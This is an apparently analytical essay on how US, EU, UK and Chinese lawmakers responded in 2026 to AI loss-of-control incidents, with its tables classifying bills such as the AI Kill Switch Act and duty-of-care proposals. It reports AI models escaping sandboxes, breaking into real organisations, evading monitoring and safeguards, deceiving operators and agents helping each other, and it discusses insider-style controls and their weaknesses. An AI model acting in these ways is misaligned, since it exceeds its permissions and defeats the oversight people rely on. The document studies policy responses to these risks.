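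The Senate Republican leader, John Thune, negotiated a separate bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the commerce committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Stan (2026) summarises Reuters' account of the bill in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Developers of the most capable models would owe a duty of care, meaning they must design their products to try to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. By mid-September the negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the negotiators also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

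This bill's classification depends on how it defines "catastrophic". Cruz described the talks as being about catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". If the final definition follows his description, a developer could meet its duty by ensuring its models refuse to help terrorists, and a model that attacked strangers' networks unprompted might fall outside the law. A definition that included loss of control would extend the duty beyond misuse. Cruz's wording could narrow the safeguard directly because it might end up in the statute.

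Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 18 September. The bill would require developers to let the NSA examine powerful models before release for their potential use in cyberattacks or in making chemical, biological or radiological weapons (Mills 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). Gottheimer also introduced a bill to keep Chinese models with downloadable weights off federal systems.

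This pair of bills fits the claim better than any other proposal of the period. Two months after OpenAI's disclosure, Gottheimer proposed making the June order's voluntary hacking test compulsory and extending it to weapons. But the tests Mills describes would not check whether a model deceives its overseers or escapes from its test environment. The NSA would learn whether a model could break into a company, but not whether it tended to do so. Still, compulsory access would give officials a chance to notice strange behaviour, which the voluntary scheme does not guarantee.

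At the other extreme, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the list of traits would cover existing systems. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

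| Proposal | Main measures | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A working means of shutdown, and federal power to order its use | System-directed |
| FRONTIER Act | Audits, incident reports, risk assessments | Two-purpose |
| Senate duty of care | A duty to prevent catastrophe, and power to block a release | Two-purpose, or mainly outsider-directed if it covers only weapons |
| American AI Security Act | NSA tests for cyberattacks and weapons | Two-purpose (cyber) and outsider-directed (weapons) |
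| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban on certain systems and a pause | System-directed |
| Cantwell's framework | Standards on loss of control, continuous testing, audits | Two-purpose and system-directed |
| Unsigned November framework | Hazard levels, federal examiners inside companies | Two-purpose |

These labels follow the sponsors' descriptions and news accounts, and the final wording could change several of them. Five of the seven proposals would deal with loss of control, either by name or through their main measure: the kill switch bill, the ban, Cantwell's framework, the unsigned framework and probably the FRONTIER Act, through its assessments of catastrophic risk. They differ greatly from the June order, which has no safeguards directed at AI systems themselves. However, members of Congress can easily introduce a bill, while a president who issues an order has to carry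 it out.

In July, Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires frontier developers to manage catastrophic risks. Legislators had probably voted on it before OpenAI's disclosure, since their session normally finishes by the end of May. On 18 September, California Governor Newsom issued an order that advanced independent oversight and directed officials to explore a kill switch, according to Mills.

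### Security officials and system failures

On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force he called the "Super Intelligence Force". Its other members included the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump said the group would keep America in the lead and protect the interests of all Americans. The week before, he had hosted AI executives at the White House and announced a voluntary accord under which the companies would in effect police themselves.

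The appointment looks like a case of security agencies taking charge, though Trump's announcement said little about enemies and stressed American leadership and improving people's lives. That supports critics who look for securitization in routine practice rather than in speeches. But Clayton is a lawyer who previously ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, so the person may matter more here than the office. Trump also said the task force would consult consumer and religious groups, among others.

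Senators soon took their concerns about system failures to the task force. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, and Mike Rounds, the Republican chairman of an armed services subcommittee on cyber security, wrote to Clayton and the White House science adviser on 13 October. They cited "tens of thousands of incidents" that companies and researchers were examining, in which models had escaped sandboxes (sealed-off test environments), got around safeguards or evaded monitoring (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*). They asked for faster work on safety standards, more money and expertise for CAISSI, and outside testers to supplement the government's.

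The figure covers many kinds of unexpected action, and Anthropic's first search found only six test runs in which a model had broken into a real organisation. The senators also asked the government to test models for "serious national security risks", although most of their examples were of models disobeying developers. They apparently saw no conflict between the two, but someone who read only the request for tests could easily think it was about hostile states.

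Cantwell had proposed a division of labour a week earlier, in a six-point framework for legislation. NIST would set standards for frontier models, covering loss of control and agents "escaping secure testing environments". Government and independent testers would examine the models continuously, and developers would report incidents, including models that improved themselves without human instruction. A committee aide told Roll Call (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026) that tests for biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while independent testers might be suited to checking whether agents deceive their operators.

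Dividing the work this way would address the worry that intelligence officers know how to look for weapons but not for deception. It could also bring back the neglect of deception in another form. The NSA has a guaranteed budget and can demand classified information, whereas independent testers depend on contracts and the developer's cooperation. If Congress funded only the government half, permanent staff would test for misuse, while testing for deception would depend on whatever money was left. Cantwell had not yet written a bill or settled how to enforce the standards.

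The most thorough attempt to put loss of control into security language is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026). The copy hosted by the Washington Sun, a news site, names no author or sponsor, though its appeals to courage and to protecting the American people read like a politician's. It has three parts:

1. Civilian, health, defence and intelligence agencies would agree hazard levels for AI within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would carry its own required safeguards, as laboratories that handle dangerous germs must meet stricter rules at each higher biosafety level.
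2. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, as they do at big banks and nuclear power plants, and would have full access to facilities and models while developers were still building them.
3. AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions would have to pass independent tests like those for weapons. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks could face penalties and have to pay for the harm.

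The second part would cover the stage at which the 2026 break-ins happened, which the June order and most of the EU's rules do not. The text begins with biological weapons and cyberattacks, but it also requires safeguards to match each model's hazard level, and the hazard scale includes loss of control. It limits examiners strictly to national security and excludes content moderation, so a chatbot that encouraged a suicidal teenager would probably be outside their remit. This leaves out everyday errors, much as Kyle dropped bias when he changed the British institute's remit.

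### Treating the model as an insider

In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, 2026). In security work, an insider is someone with legitimate access to an organisation, such as an employee or contractor.

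Security staff have dealt with insiders for decades, and their usual methods fit AI agents well. They give each person only the access the job needs, keep records of what people do, require a second person to approve dangerous actions and withdraw access quickly when something looks wrong. None of these methods depends on knowing why an insider misbehaves. The same controls apply to a clerk who deletes a database by accident, one whom a criminal has tricked and one who wants revenge. Applied to a model, they would cover error, prompt injection and deception.

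Adversary framing widens the choice of safeguards when it treats the AI system itself as the possible adversary. Security agencies also understand insider risk, so officials who find "alignment" obscure may accept a rule about access. Lieu made a similar case for the kill switch bill, warning that powerful systems can "go rogue" and resist human intervention.

The comparison with a disloyal employee fails in some important ways. Requiring a second person's approval relies on two people rarely making the same mistake. Suppose each approver wrongly lets through 10% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, both will let through 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If the approvers are two copies of one model that fail on exactly the same cases, the figure stays at 10%. OpenAI's agents also tended to help each other, which a company planning for a lone disloyal employee would not have expected.

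Insider controls also limit what a system may do, but many failures happen within those limits. The chatbot that invented a bereavement fare, for example, was allowed to answer the passenger. Someone who thinks mainly about insiders will restrict access and watch for suspicious behavior, and may leave accuracy to others.

A third difficulty is assigning blame. Threats of dismissal or prison deter some employees, but a court cannot punish a model, so the company that built or deployed it has to be responsible. Calling a model "rogue" can obscure that responsibility and the companies' own mistakes in running the tests. Penalties for companies and the threat of lawsuits would correct for this. On 7 October a House Democrat published a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported.

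Fear of an unreliable insider can also lead to safeguards that make AI systems harder to switch off. Trump's June memorandum on military AI treats suppliers as the untrusted party and bars them from disabling systems that soldiers depend on (The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*). Under the kill switch bill, by contrast, the government would order companies to shut models down. The two rules could coexist, since the government would approve a shutdown it had ordered.

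### The case for pacing and the case against it

Amodei called for a slowdown in September and set out legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) in November. The plan would bring in mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. It would also impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

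The waiting period is a system-directed safeguard, because it limits what a model may do inside the company that built it before anyone has had time to study it. The outside tests and evaluators could serve both purposes. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a related measure that would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

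David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain, for instance by imposing costs that only large firms can afford. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had all backed the September call, which could reflect a shared fear or a shared interest. The charge is strongest against assessments and audits, because their cost falls hardest on small developers, and weaker against the wait, which would hold back whoever has the strongest model.

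When Sacks attacked Biden's order, he complained that it restrained American companies without regard to China. His reported objection this time was about self-interested companies, not China, so opponents of system-directed safeguards can make their case without a foreign enemy.

Competition with China remains the more serious practical objection. If the leading Chinese developer is four months behind the leading American one and does not wait, a 60-day wait could use up about half of the American lead, and a 90-day wait about three-quarters. These are upper estimates for a single wait, because engineers could still work without the new model's help. A wait before every new generation would use up more of the lead.

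The calculation depends on China doing nothing similar. In September, TC260, the Chinese committee that writes cyber security standards, published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which makes preventing loss of control one of five governing principles and includes a framework for managing the risks of AI agents. Its drafters warned that AI was beginning to improve itself, and that people might be unable to predict or control the speed and direction of its progress. The framework is guidance, so it does not show that Chinese companies would accept a delay, but it does show that loss of control is an official concern in both countries. That makes a mutual rule easier to imagine than the idea of a race between them suggests.

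Supporters of safeguards, like their opponents, appealed to American leadership. Obernolte said the FRONTIER Act would keep the United States the global leader in AI, and Cantwell said America could lead by building safer and more secure systems.

The executive branch was more inclined to focus on outside adversaries. The White House finished its framework in August, after the break-ins became public, but kept it centred on a voluntary test of hacking ability. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress were meanwhile demanding urgent action to understand and prevent such incidents. The June order had already settled what agencies should test, so officials had little time or authority to change course by August. Their first clear response to failures of the AI systems themselves was the voluntary guidance on "control incidents" in October.

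### Responses in Europe and Britain

The EU needed no new law to make developers consider loss of control, so the break-ins tested its enforcement more than its priorities. The AI Office's enforcement powers began less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, but the AI Act still covered models only weakly before release.

France pursued a voluntary agreement alongside the law. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). Both promises are useful whether a spy or a model causes an incident. The United States, China, Google and Meta did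 not sign, which fits Sears's view that efforts to protect everyone depend on agreement among the great powers.

In Britain, ministers responded through the cyber security bill, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further in November. Its MPs wrote that recent incidents in which agents broke out of test environments and accessed government systems had damaged public trust. They recommended combining five approaches, including criminal penalties for people who misuse models and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, similar to the American senators' duty of care. They also began collecting evidence for a global convention on AI safety, to coincide with Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

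### Following the same people before and after

Following the same officials and institutions from before July to after it is fairer than comparing all the proposals from each period. Different people wrote the two sets of proposals, so comparing them would mislead.

| Who | Before the disclosures | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cantwell | Co-sponsored a bill for voluntary testing standards | Proposed standards on loss of control, continuous testing and audits |
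| House supporters of a national framework | Audits and incident reporting | The same, with one member seeking rules on containment |
| White House | Voluntary test of hacking ability | The same test, an accord with companies and a task force under the intelligence director |
| CAISI, now CAISSI | Remit without loss of control | The same remit, but voluntary guidance on control incidents |
| British ministers | Cyber security bill mostly about attackers | Proposed powers to test AI companies, with loss of control under consideration |

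Four of the five moved in some way towards safeguards on the AI systems themselves, and the White House moved least. None dropped a measure against outsiders to make room for these safeguards. This is evidence against the strong claim that blaming adversaries keeps governments from recognising system failure. It is consistent with the weaker claim that officials act on system failure only after an accident that resembles an attack.

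Even this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the break-ins. Congressional elections took place in November, and Roll Call noted that Cantwell might return as commerce committee chair if Democrats won the Senate, which gave her a reason to publish an ambitious agenda. Whistleblowers were also describing risks inside the companies, and the unsigned framework cites them alongside the near misses. Models were becoming much better at finding software flaws, as Cantwell and Rounds told Clayton, so demands for testing would probably have grown even without the break-ins.

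AI companies and their employees also shaped the debate. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) listed autonomy and alignment among "threats to national security" on 2 June, the day Trump signed the order and seven weeks before OpenAI's own disclosure. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development. These appeals may have influenced some of the later legislation more than what happened at Hugging Face did.

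In October OpenAI presented an attack by its own models as a lesson for cyber security. Its paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes stronger alignment and monitoring, but it also asks governments to require developers, the services that host models, the businesses that deploy them and their users to secure the systems they control. Better defences everywhere would have made the attack harder, but the proposal also spreads responsibility for a failure that began inside one company. A legislator who adopted it in full could regulate the victims of the next break-in as heavily as its source.
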